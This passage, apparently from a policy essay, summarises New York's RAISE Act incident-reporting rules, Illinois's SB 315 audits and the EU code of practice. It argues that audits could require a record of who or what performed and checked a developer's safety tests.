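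New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). A faulty analysis that caused no visible harm probably wouldn't count as a critical incident. If an incident cast doubt on a model's earlier research, a searchable record would let the company list the affected results within either deadline, though rechecking them could take much longer.

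Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to report to regulators on how they assess and reduce the most serious risks. None of these measures requires a contribution record. The Illinois audits may be the best chance to introduce one, because an auditor judging whether a company follows its own safety framework could reasonably ask who, or what, did the tests and who checked them.
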